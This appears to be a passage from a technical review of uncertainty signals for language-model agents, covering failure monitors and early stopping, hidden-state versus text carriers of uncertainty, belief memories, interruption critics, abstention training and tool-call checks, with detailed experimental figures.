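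A developer deciding whether to stop a run also needs to know whether the partial work is worth keeping. Bulut took 13 long stretches of reasoning by Ministral-3 3B and compared continuing from them with starting again. In the nine cases where the total number of tokens could be matched exactly, continuing always had the higher success rate, by a median of 31 percentage points. The comparison is biased toward continuing, because Bulut had selected stretches from which the model often reached the right answer. With up to 8,192 tokens, a fresh start reached a success rate of at least 75% on 11 of the 13 problems. For this model, stopping a good run therefore mostly meant using extra tokens, since it could usually still find the answer.

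Whether a restart helps depends on the model. Among problems that the models did not solve almost immediately, increasing the restart budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens raised the share that Ministral solved from 0% to 79%. For Gemma-4 E4B, the share stayed between 10% and 12%.

### How accurate a monitor must be for stopping to pay

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to test what a developer could gain from each kind of signal. In their simulation, a policy chooses a task and draws one of that task's recorded runs at random. The run's tokens count against a fixed budget, and its recorded outcome determines whether the task is solved. The score is the number of different tasks solved within the budget.

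Information about task difficulty roughly tripled the number of tasks solved. With 2 million tokens, a policy that took the tasks in turn solved an average of 53.0 of the 500 tasks with Qwen3.6. A policy that started with the tasks Laguna had solved most often, relative to the tokens they required, solved 166.6. Using Qwen3.6's true success rates instead would have raised this only to 172.9. Laguna's results worked well for ranking the tasks because the two models tended to fail on the same ones, with a correlation of 0.863 between their success rates.

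Part of the improvement may come from knowing how many tokens each task uses. Every policy except taking turns used the average number of tokens per task, calculated from the same recorded runs, which a developer would not have for new tasks. Difficulty estimates from a less similar setting can also lower performance. For Qwen3-Coder, a policy that started with estimates from the SWE-agent runs solved 46.1 tasks, while one that learned from scratch solved 52.5.

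Early stopping did not help. The researchers tuned the stopping thresholds on half of the Laguna tasks and tested them on the other half, using Automata as the monitor after five turns. Adding early stopping to a policy that learned which tasks to attempt reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but this drop could be due to chance. Early stopping alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than task selection alone, and did no better than taking turns.

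They then simulated monitors of different accuracy. Early stopping increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor had a within-task AUROC of at least about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. The required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00 if the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks. For Qwen3-Coder, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

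An example shows why the requirement is so high. Suppose an agent solves one task per 50,000 tokens on average and needs another 20,000 to finish its current run. Those tokens could solve 0.4 tasks elsewhere, so the developer should stop the run only if its chance of success is below 40%. If the developer has chosen tasks well, runs might start with a 90% chance of success. To lower that estimate to 40%, the monitor has to produce a score that is 13.5 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

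If the scores of failing and successful runs follow normal distributions with the same spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.55 would almost never produce such a strong warning. One with an AUROC of 0.90 would produce it in about 30% of failing runs and 1% of successful ones. Stopping also becomes easier to justify with a larger budget, possibly because the agent has solved the easy tasks and moved on to harder ones, where more runs fail.

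### What remains of the earlier hidden-state results

Ruan and colleagues tested their probes on tasks that were not in the training data, so their results are still evidence that hidden states can predict failure on unfamiliar tasks. But their AUROCs do not show that the probes detected runs going wrong. In TextCraft, they had eight runs of each of 100 tasks, so after the first round at most 1% of the pairs of a successful and a failed run came from the same task. The pooled AUROC of 0.86 would therefore differ by at most 0.005 between a probe that ranked runs of the same task perfectly and one that ranked them at random. They did not report a within-task AUROC, although they could have calculated one from the repeated runs.

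Their savings in computation could also come from a difficulty signal. In the Django example, a rule that stopped every attempt at django-10973 would stop nine of the ten failures and keep nine of the ten successes. This meets a 90% recall target, but the agent would never solve django-10973. The rule would lose one success in ten if scored by successful runs, as Ruan and colleagues did, but one task in two if scored by distinct tasks solved, as in the replay experiments. This difference in scoring may explain some of the disagreement between the studies.

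There are also reasons to think that their probes detected more than difficulty. Their agents used small models, and the later study found that weaker models tend to fail more predictably. Their runs were short, so each round covered a larger part of the task than a turn in a long coding run. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the AUROC rose sharply between the first and third rounds. The agent had the task description from the start, so the extra information probably came from the interaction. That information could still concern the task rather than the particular run, since different attempts to find the same product may return similar search results.

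Stopping later may work better. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* was trained partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, and it raised no alarms in the first 20 steps. It reduced token use by 15% to 20% when allowed to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

Silva and colleagues reported higher AUROCs for these same coding runs, but their results do not conflict with the within-task results. Their AUROCs are for predicting the current state of the code, not the outcome of the run. They also pool many tasks, so recognizing easy tasks could account for part of the higher scores.

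Whether a difficulty signal is good enough depends on the decision. To decide whether to check a finished output, a developer needs the probability that it is wrong, regardless of whether the risk comes from the task or the run. A difficulty signal can also help a developer decide whether to send a task to a stronger model or skip it. It cannot help choose the best of several attempts at one task, because it gives them all the same score.

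### Probes under adversarial conditions

A probe may also fail because conditions change after its training. To test this, Bhandari and Lingthep applied their probes for wrong tool calls to new tasks, both in ordinary runs and under three kinds of adversarial interference with the agent's instructions or tools. The test covered 96 AgentDojo tasks. They compared the probes with token entropy, the average log-probability of the call's tokens, and self-consistency, which measures how often four samples produce the same call.

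Two of these simpler scores, entropy and log-probability, had a higher AUROC than the probe in all 12 combinations of three models and four conditions. The third, self-consistency, had a higher AUROC in eight. All three had a statistically significant advantage for Qwen2.5-14B under one type of interference, but the other differences could be due to chance.

The change in conditions explains only part of this. Under two of the three types of interference, the probes did about as well as in ordinary runs, and sometimes slightly better. Under the third, the AUROC fell for all three models:

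| Model | Ordinary runs | Third type of interference | Entropy, third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.699 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.575 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.431 | 0.758 |

Entropy held up much better under this interference, and improved slightly for Qwen2.5-14B. The experiment does not show why the probe's ranking partly reversed for that model. Some predictions came from a general probe because there were too few examples to train one for that step of the task. Leaving those predictions out barely changed the result (from 0.431 to 0.428).

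These AUROCs are also pooled, and nearly all the pairs compare calls from different tasks, so part of the simpler scores' advantage may come from task difficulty. The comparison also leaves out 311 errors in which the agent should have called a tool but did not. Entropy and log-probability cannot be computed for these errors because there is no call to measure. The probe could still flag them because it reads the hidden state before the call would begin.

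## Passing uncertainty from one component to the next

The monitors described so far evaluate a run from the outside. A developer can also pass uncertainty along with the output, so that the next component can take it into account. The uncertainty can take the form of a score or a written explanation, and Shi and colleagues also propose conveying it through hidden states. The sender converts its hidden states into a few vectors and inserts those vectors into the receiver's input, where the vectors for ordinary words would go.

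Most receivers can process a number or a sentence, but vectors need a receiver trained to interpret them. This training is worthwhile only if vectors lead to better decisions than numbers or sentences do.

### A score, a sentence or a hidden state

Shi and colleagues compared these carriers in their search-agent experiment, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and HotpotQA questions. From what the agent had passed on, a second program predicted whether its 20 sampled answers to a question had high semantic entropy:

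| What the agent passes on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and a text description of the doubt | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 0.893 |

Most of these accuracies are unimpressive because most of the questions were uncertain. The paper classes 78% of 200 easy questions, 82% of 200 medium questions and 77% of 200 hard questions as highly uncertain, or 79% overall. A program that always predicted "uncertain" would be right 79% of the time on these questions. That is more accurate than using the answer alone or the score, and about as accurate as using the text. Only the hidden states were clearly more accurate. The comparison is approximate because the 79% comes from a strict definition of high uncertainty, under which no single meaning could account for more than half the samples, and the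 test questions may have had a different proportion of uncertain ones. AUROC does not depend on that proportion, so the order of the four carriers is unaffected.

The experiment also doesn't show that a single number is too little to pass on. The label comes from applying a cutoff to the semantic entropy, which is a single number, so an agent that sent its semantic entropy would have allowed a nearly perfect prediction. The classifier that reads the hidden states also produces one number, and the AUROC would still have been 0.874 if the agent had run the classifier itself and sent only that number. The score in the experiment was evidently weaker, but the paper gives almost no detail about how the researchers produced it or the text description. Their result therefore supports computing a score from hidden states, as semantic entropy probes do, more than it supports sending the hidden states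 themselves.

Shi and colleagues did not test their main argument for vectors, which is that a number is not enough to determine how to respond to uncertainty. The receiver predicted only answer spread, not errors, and did not have to choose whether to search again, ask the user or abstain. They separately report that downstream models were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal, but this could also happen if the receiver simply trusted every output less.

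### Whether the receiver uses the message

*LatentLens* (2026) points out that a hidden state can contain useful information without being a useful input for another model. Better results after a handoff also don't prove that the models communicated. According to *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), a message can change a receiver's behavior even if the receiver uses nothing specific to the current case. For example, extra vectors might just make the receiver more careful in general. To test whether the receiver uses case-specific information, researchers replace the message and keep everything else the same.

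*LatBridge* (2026) studied agents that communicate through hidden states, and replaced the message for one problem with the message for another problem of the same type. With Qwen models as receivers, average accuracy fell from 22.7% to 0.4% on math problems and from 30.4% to 7.5% on the household tasks in ALFWorld. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) also found that removing or replacing hidden messages changed the receiver's output in the predicted direction. The receivers in these experiments used the specific content of the messages, but that content was mostly information about the task rather than about uncertainty.

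A replacement test measures how much the receiver relies on a message, which can differ from how much the message helps. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), agents learn to use one another's plain confidence scores when deciding whether to look something up. Replacing these scores with random values made the receiver's decisions worse. When the scores were marked as unavailable, the receiver judged the content for itself and kept its accuracy, though its own confidence estimates became worse. A fair test of how much a message helps therefore needs a comparison with a receiver that has learned to work without it.

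### How LProp revises inherited doubt

LProp (Shi et al., November 2026) has been through such a comparison. Its two parts are a risk reader, which estimates the chance that a finished answer is wrong, and a carrier, which passes the competing answers to the next component. The language model's weights stay fixed.

The risk reader goes through the agent's run step by step. At each step, it receives 64 numbers that summarize the hidden state, along with the average and maximum negative log-probability of the tokens, the length of the output, and whether the software could parse the action. It maintains a probability distribution q over four risk levels, spaced evenly from 0.001 to 0.999, and updates it as follows:

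q_t = normalize[(q_{t−1} T_t) ⊙ o_t]

A small trained network computes T_t and o_t from the features of the current step. T_t moves probability between the risk levels, and o_t gives more weight to the levels that fit the features (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry). The final risk estimate is the average of the four levels, weighted by q. If q ends at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, from the lowest level to the highest, the estimate is about 0.67.

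The table compares the reader with the best of seven other uncertainty measures. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning:

| Model and questions | AUROC, best other measure | AUROC, risk reader | Accuracy after rejecting 30%, best other measure | Accuracy after rejecting 30%, risk reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.753 | 0.808 | 80.6% | 83.4% |
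| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.903 | 70.4% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.694 | 0.719 | 74.5% | 74.7% |

Semantic entropy was the best of the other measures on HotpotQA. On StrategyQA, the gain in accuracy is one or two more right answers among the 717 left after the rejections, which could easily be due to chance. Part of the reader's lead may also come from its 512 labeled training questions and the token statistics rather than from the hidden states.

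The carrier keeps the alternatives that a risk estimate leaves out. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, it contains every option. For open questions, the sender generates four answers, merges duplicates and adds an entry called OTHER for everything else. Each entry has an answer, a vector of 64 numbers and a weight, and the weights sum to 1. For questions with fixed options, the sender appends each option to its prompt and derives the vector from the resulting hidden state. The initial weights come from the scores the sender's model gives the candidate answers.

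When new evidence arrives, LProp revises the weights in two steps:

m_i = (1 − α) b_i + α p_i
w_i = m_i exp(ρ_i) / Σ_j m_j exp(ρ_j)

Here b_i is the inherited weight of candidate i, and p_i is the probability the model gives it from the public evidence, without the sender's private documents. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much to rely on that evidence. The adjustment ρ_i comes from a trained network that takes the candidate's vector and the evidence as input. The vector matters because the same evidence can have a different effect depending on why the sender favored a candidate.

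Suppose a sender has read some private documents and passes on two dates for Georgia's current flag, 2003 with a weight of 0.70 and 2004 with 0.30. The receiver then finds a page about the country, which by itself would give 2004 a probability of 0.80. With α = 0.5, the mixture is 0.45 for 2003 and 0.55 for 2004. If the network's adjustments are −0.4 and +0.4, the calculation continues:

2003: 0.45 × e^(−0.4) = 0.302
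2004: 0.55 × e^(0.4) = 0.820

Dividing by the sum, 1.122, gives new weights of 0.27 and 0.73. LProp now answers 2004 and reports an uncertainty of 0.27, which is 1 minus the weight of the chosen answer. For yes-or-no questions, LProp sets α to 0 and uses only the adjustments. With α at 0, the same adjustments would leave 2003 narrowly ahead, with a weight of 0.51.

In a recorded example involving a statistics question, the sender gave answer D a weight of 0.916. A second solution moved most of the weight to B, which received 0.769, and a check of that solution raised B to 0.873. The reported uncertainty rose from 0.08 to 0.23 when the answer changed, then fell to 0.13 after the check. Shi and colleagues picked this example after the fact, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

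### What the vectors contribute

The main experiments split each question's evidence between a sender and a receiver that run on the same model. On HotpotQA, the sender typically reads five passages, and the receiver gets the carrier, then three more passages, then another two. The setup is similar on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. On math questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, the sender works from a private draft, and the receiver later sees a separate solution and a check of that solution.

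Shi and colleagues compared LProp with four other methods for tracking uncertainty over a run. The table gives the best result among those four for each measure. F1 is the same as accuracy except on HotpotQA, where it gives partial credit for overlapping words:

| Model and questions | F1, best other method | F1, LProp | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BoolQ | 0.787 | 0.831 | 0.704 | 0.796 |
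| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.601 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU math | 0.892 | 0.895 | 0.667 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.747 |
| Mistral-7B, BoolQ | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.579 | 0.766 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.592 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.616 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU math | 0.468 | 0.589 | 0.450 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 0.290 | 0.402 | 0.601 | 0.850 |

LProp did best in all eight settings, though for Qwen on the math questions its lead in F1 was one question out of 314. The improvement in detecting errors was larger and more consistent.

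Much of this lead may come from training. LProp learned its update from between 512 and 4,096 labeled questions in each setting. Three of the other methods only estimate uncertainty and cannot revise an answer, so the researchers added one reflection on the estimate at the end of each run. The fourth prompts the model to reflect during the run when its uncertainty is high.

The ablations are a better test of the vectors, because they keep the questions and evidence the same and change what the receiver gets or how it processes it. The table shows the number of right answers with Qwen3-8B:

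| What the receiver gets | BoolQ (1,000 questions) | StrategyQA (480) | MMLU math (314) | HotpotQA (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (the sender's first answer) | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Weights only | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
| Weights only, different network of LProp's size | 819 | 334 | 276 | 247 |
| A 128-token text summary | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Weights and vectors (LProp) | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

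LProp answered 75 more of the 2,306 questions correctly than the weights-only network of the same size, a gain of 3.3 percentage points. Shi and colleagues had trained that network to work without the vectors, so this is a fair estimate of what the vectors add. LProp beat the text summary by only 35 questions, or 1.5 points. The text version may have been at a disadvantage, since they do not list it among the controls they retrained.

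The text summary describes the sender's private evidence but not its uncertainty, yet it did nearly as well. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from passing on evidence. The vectors probably carry some of that evidence too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the sender's uncertainty.

Replacing the vectors with random noise reduced the number of right answers on the four question sets to 747, 279, 258 and 234. On three of the sets, that is worse than keeping the sender's first answer. As with the random confidence scores, this shows that the receiver relies on the message, and that a corrupted message can be worse than no message.

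LProp used fewer tokens than the four other methods in every setting, but the gap varied. On BoolQ with Qwen, it used 578 tokens per question, compared with 1,633 for the method with the next-lowest count. On HotpotQA with Mistral, the figures were 11,223 and 12,711. These counts leave out training and do not measure time or memory. The paper gives no token count for the text-summary version, although that would be the most useful comparison for a developer choosing between text and vectors.

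LProp also cannot choose an answer that is missing from its candidates. It corrected 182 of 291 wrong first answers on BoolQ, where both possible answers are always candidates, but only 21 of 267 on HotpotQA. If the sender makes a committed error, all four of its samples will usually agree, and the carrier will contain only that wrong answer and OTHER. New evidence can raise the reported uncertainty by shifting weight to OTHER, but LProp would still return the wrong answer because it never selects OTHER. Another part of the system would have to detect the high uncertainty and look for a new candidate.

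The carrier is also tied to one model. Shi and colleagues fitted its projections and update network to each model's hidden states, so a developer who changed the model might have to refit them. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of communication through internal representations, describes the same restriction for hidden-state messages in general. A trained interface can get around this restriction, and *LatBridge* used one to pass messages from a Qwen model to a Llama model. A confidence score or a sentence needs no such interface, although the receiver may still have to learn how far to trust it.

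### Beliefs in sentences and in vectors

The next component can also be the same agent one step later. A long run's history may become too long to process at every step, so some agents discard it and carry forward a short memory. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes existing memory systems for recording conclusions from incomplete evidence as if they were facts. Two systems from 2026 avoid this, one by recording uncertainty as text and the other by storing it as vectors.

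*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses two small language models. The first reads the goal, the previous memory and the latest observation, and writes a list of short claims, each labelled confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The second model sees the goal, the list and the latest observation, and picks the next action. In one cooking game, the list describes the pantry's south exit as "possible" while the door is closed and "confirmed" after the agent opens it.

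The researchers trained both models by reinforcement learning on one type of text adventure and tested them on three. With Qwen3-4B, the system completed 79.3% of the games on average, compared with 74.0% for the same model trained to act on the full history. With Qwen2.5-3B, it completed 72.8%, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. In the cooking games, however, Qwen3-4B completed more with the full history than with the written memory (75.5% compared with 69.0%) and needed fewer steps.

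The labels seem to matter. With only two labels, confirmed and unknown, the average fell from 79.3% to 65.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.8% to 68.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. In another test, the researchers trained only the model that chooses actions. It completed 56.7% of the games when the memory was a list of labeled claims and 45.3% when it was a plain summary. The gap was similar for the other model. Part of this difference may come from splitting the memory into separate claims, which could help even without labels.

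A label can be useful without being well calibrated. Singh and colleagues converted the labels to probabilities, from 1 for "confirmed" to 0 for "unknown", and had a larger language model check the claims. The Brier score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14, but always guessing 0.5 would score better, at 0.25. Part of the error comes from converting "unknown" to 0, since the label normally means a lack of evidence, not that a claim is false. In the first few steps, 68% of the "unknown" claims were true, so scoring them as 0 gives an average squared error of 0.68, whereas scoring them as 0.5 would give 0.25. At least 95% of the "confirmed" claims were true.

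*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the memory as vectors instead. One shared vector holds what the agent has learned so far, and eight more represent competing hypotheses, each with a weight. The agent, built on Qwen3-8B, receives the memory as 12 extra input vectors, four derived from the shared vector and eight from the hypotheses. This number stays the same however long the run lasts.

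After each action, LAMB calculates how well each hypothesis predicted the outcome:

ε_i = ln p_i − (1/K) Σ_j ln p_j

Here p_i is the probability of the observed outcome under hypothesis i, and K is the number of hypotheses. Suppose there are two hypotheses, one that a mug is in the cabinet and the other that it is in the sink. The agent opens the cabinet and finds it empty. If this outcome had a probability of 0.05 under the cabinet hypothesis and 0.90 under the sink hypothesis, ε is −1.45 for the cabinet and +1.45 for the sink. With equal starting weights, Bayes' rule would give the sink a probability of about 95%. LAMB instead feeds ε into a trained network that updates the hypothesis vectors, then computes new weights from the updated vectors, so the weights may differ from those given by Bayes' rule.

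Whole hypotheses can represent facts that depend on each other. If the memory stored a 50% chance that the mug is in the cabinet and a 50% chance that it is in the sink as independent facts, it would imply a 25% chance that the mug is in both places and a 25% chance that it is in neither. Two hypotheses that each place the mug in one location rule out both impossible cases. In Agent-BRACE, each claim has its own label, so labeling both locations "possible" doesn't convey that only one can be right. A written claim could state this directly, but the model would have to generate that claim.

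### Results and costs

Ding and colleagues tested LAMB on household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), grid-world puzzles (BabyAI) and a survival game (Crafter). The table gives the success rate for the first two and the average progress for the others, in percent. PABU is an earlier system that keeps a written record of its progress without confidence labels:

| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
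|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the tasks, full history | 62.5 | 40.5 | 81.8 | 6.8 |
| Agent-BRACE | 30.5 | 28.0 | 71.7 | 7.0 |
| PABU | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 32.3 |
| LAMB | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no task training, full history | 97.5 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 50.9 |

The gap between LAMB and Agent-BRACE is too large to attribute to the difference between vectors and sentences. LAMB learned from expert demonstrations, while Agent-BRACE learned mostly by trial and error. Singh and colleagues had also measured a low success rate on ALFWorld themselves, 30.7%, only 2.8 points above the same model with the full history. PABU is a closer comparison, but it does not record uncertainty, so the difference could come from the vectors, the competing hypotheses or the training.

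LAMB's ablations better isolate the effect of the hypotheses. Without the hypothesis vectors, its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 92.5% to 86.0%. With no memory in the agent's input, it was 80.0%. ALFWorld therefore requires less memory than its long runs suggest, and the hypotheses account for about half of what the memory adds. Replacing the memory with 12 unstructured vectors lowered success to 46.5%, far below the 80.0% with no memory. Vectors that the model cannot use well can therefore be worse than none, which fits the warning in *LatentLens*.

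Keeping the memory in vectors saves tokens because the agent does not have to write it out as text. On ALFWorld, LAMB processed 4,015 input tokens per task and generated 211, compared with 5,037 and 499 for PABU. It also took less than half the time, 18.5 seconds instead of 42.0. But fewer tokens do not always mean a faster agent. AgentEvol, another trained agent, took only 12.3 seconds despite reading 19,185 tokens. Agent-BRACE also keeps the agent's input at a nearly constant length, but a second model has to rewrite the list of claims at every step, and the list can be up to 1,024 tokens long.

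### What a person can check

A written memory lets people find mistakes. In the pantry example, one claim in the list is that the shelf is empty "as observed", and the next is that its contents are unknown. Any reader can see the conflict, and a developer could correct the list before the agent acts on it. The model that chooses the action receives the list in place of the history, so the list is more than an explanation added afterwards, although the model may still ignore some of the claims.

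LAMB's vectors have to be decoded, so Ding and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which of four observations the agent had made earlier in a run. Eight steps later, the probes could still identify the observation from the shared vector with 98.4% accuracy. To examine the hypotheses, they fed each vector alone to the language model and recorded the ten most likely words. At the last layer, two hypotheses shared about three of these ten words on average. The hypotheses therefore differ, but this comparison does not show what each one represents. They also did not test whether the weights are calibrated.

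During training, LAMB also learns to use each hypothesis to predict facts about the simulated world, such as where an object is. A developer could probably use these predictions to inspect the memory, but only for the kinds of fact in the training data.

Readable memory can lose information that vectors keep. When a language model read PABU's summaries, it identified the right observation from eight steps earlier 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 100% when the model read the full text history, and also 100% in the test on LAMB's shared vector. The loss therefore comes from what PABU leaves out when it shortens the history, not from the use of text.

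Shi and colleagues suggest combining vectors with a readable summary when people need to inspect the system. The receiver would still act on the vectors, so someone would have to test whether the summary matches them. A test could change a hypothesis in the vectors and check that the summary and the agent's next action both change to match.

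## What happens when a signal triggers an action

Most of the experiments described so far measured how well a signal predicts failure. A smaller number used the signal to decide what the system does next, such as whether to abstain, check a tool call or start again. Acting on a good prediction can still make the result worse, because the action has drawbacks of its own. Most of these trials used text or token probabilities rather than hidden states, but the action has the same drawbacks whatever signal triggers it.

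### Interrupting an agent

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from the text of an agent's run, at each step, whether the run would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. If the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

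The table gives the success rate without the critic, followed by the best result among four versions of the intervention. GAIA is a set of general assistant tasks that require web browsing and other tools:

| Agent's model | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%, 54.7% | 18.9%, 14.5% | 5.8%, 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%, 70.3% | 34.4%, 31.1% | 14.7%, 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%, 38.5% | 46.7%, 16.7% | 16.1%, 16.6% |

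The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. To explain this, let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

so the intervention helps only if p > d / (r + d).

Suppose an agent would succeed on 60 of 100 tasks. A critic raises an alarm on 30 of the 40 runs that would fail and on 10 of the 60 that would succeed, so three in four alarms are correct. Each alarm interrupts the run, which rescues one in ten failing runs but ruins six in ten successful ones. The system gains three successes and loses six, so its success rate falls from 60% to 57%. Even a critic that caught every failure without false alarms would add only four successes.

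In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen-3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interrupting would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent in the pilot failed about 89% of the time. If an agent that failed on 40% of its tasks had the same r and d, interrupting would lower its success rate by 29 percentage points. The estimate of d is rough because the pilot agent had few successes that interrupting could ruin.

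On HotpotQA, all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded immediately. After a rollback, the agent often dropped a correct answer and began an unnecessary search. In one comparison with Qwen-3-8B, the agent succeeded on 57% of tasks without interruptions, 51% when the critic triggered interruptions and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate. Random interruptions therefore lowered the success rate by about eight points, and using the critic to choose when to interrupt recovered about two of them.

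The critic's AUROC may partly reflect task difficulty, since the test samples came from only 21 tasks. Even a better predictor would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that interrupting only the runs that would fail would raise success on HotpotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would raise it by 6.7 to 11.0 points, but would use roughly twice the compute.

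### Abstaining

Abstaining avoids this kind of disruption, but it can withhold correct answers. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested self-verification, Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false method, as a signal for when to abstain on multiple-choice questions. Self-verification requires a second pass through the model, while the simplest baseline, the probability of the chosen option, does not.

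On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the second pass raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.555 to 0.886. The error rate, averaged over all possible cutoffs for abstaining, fell from about 36% to 14%. The results were much less consistent on TruthfulQA:

| Model | AUROC, option probability | AUROC, self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 |
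| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.494 |

This baseline averages the log-probability over the tokens of each option. Summing the log-probabilities instead, which also requires no extra computation, was often better than self-verification on TruthfulQA. Rewording the verification prompt raised the score for Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620. We would expect the contrast between the two question sets if models have learned the misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets, since a model that gives a wrong answer for that reason will probably confirm it when asked again.

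A developer can also train a model to abstain, so that no separate program has to read a signal. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, using the scoring rule described earlier, with its penalty for wrong answers, as the reward. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-4B on difficult math problems, in percent. The last two columns apply the same scoring rule to 100 questions, with a penalty of 1 or 10 for each wrong answer:

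| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 60 | 35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lost only one right answer per 100 questions. With a penalty of 10, the model lost about three right answers for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their method with a model trained to state its confidence, which abstained when that confidence was too low. Their method did better when errors had a penalty and equally well when they had none.

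Training with a penalty of 20 made Qwen3-1.7B abstain on every logic puzzle. A single model that received the penalty in its prompt adjusted to it only weakly, so a developer may need to train a separate model for each level of risk. With a penalty of 1, the logic-puzzle model abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles and 10% of easy ones. It could have done this by recognizing hard puzzles, without detecting doubt about a particular answer.

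Abstention can also trigger more computation. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each math problem to their most cautious model first and moved to a less cautious one whenever a model abstained. This reached 90.0% accuracy, close to that of a majority vote among 16 samples, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to train several models.

### Checking and reconsidering an action

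Some tool calls contain errors that a program can find without any estimate of the model's uncertainty. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied calls in which coding agents refer to something that does not exist, such as a missing file. In one example, the agent tried to import `env` from a module that contained only `Env`. The study found at least one such "hallucinated" call in 46.6% of 3,560 failed runs and 32.3% of 838 successful ones.

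Part of this gap comes from length, because the failed runs had about 30 calls each and the successful ones about 16. Hallucinations made up 8.2% of calls in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones, so they are a weak sign that a run will fail. But they waste a lot of work: when an agent recovered from one, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens.

Before a call runs, StateMirror works out what the call assumes and checks those assumptions against the files, packages and functions in the project. On 2,508 labeled actions, 94% of its warnings were correct, and it caught about 72% of the hallucinated calls. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and used no tokens. The best language-model judge had an F1 score of 0.604, compared with 0.817 for StateMirror, and judges took a median of 17.7 seconds.

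In a live trial on 79 tasks, StateMirror reduced the agent's running time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, without lowering the share of tasks solved. Shan and colleagues chose tasks in which hallucinated calls had occurred, so the average saving over all tasks would probably be smaller. Under the decision rules above, a check that takes this little compute is worth running on every call, so it needs no uncertainty signal to trigger it. Uncertainty signals are more useful for checks that take more compute, and for errors that leave no trace in the environment, such as a valid search for the wrong Georgia.

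Reconsidering an action is one of those more expensive checks. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, had an agent state its confidence and explain its doubts with every action, and kept both in its memory. If confidence was below a threshold, the agent reconsidered before acting. It generated three new proposals that addressed its stated doubts, and the system chose the one with the most support, weighted by confidence. If support was still low, the agent reread its full history and tried again. The table gives success rates in percent:

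| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6 | 29.3 |
| Stated doubts in memory, no reconsidering | 65.7 | 31.4 |
| Reconsidering without a confidence signal | 66.4 | 33.4 |
| Repeated sampling with a vote | 69.5 | 37.1 |
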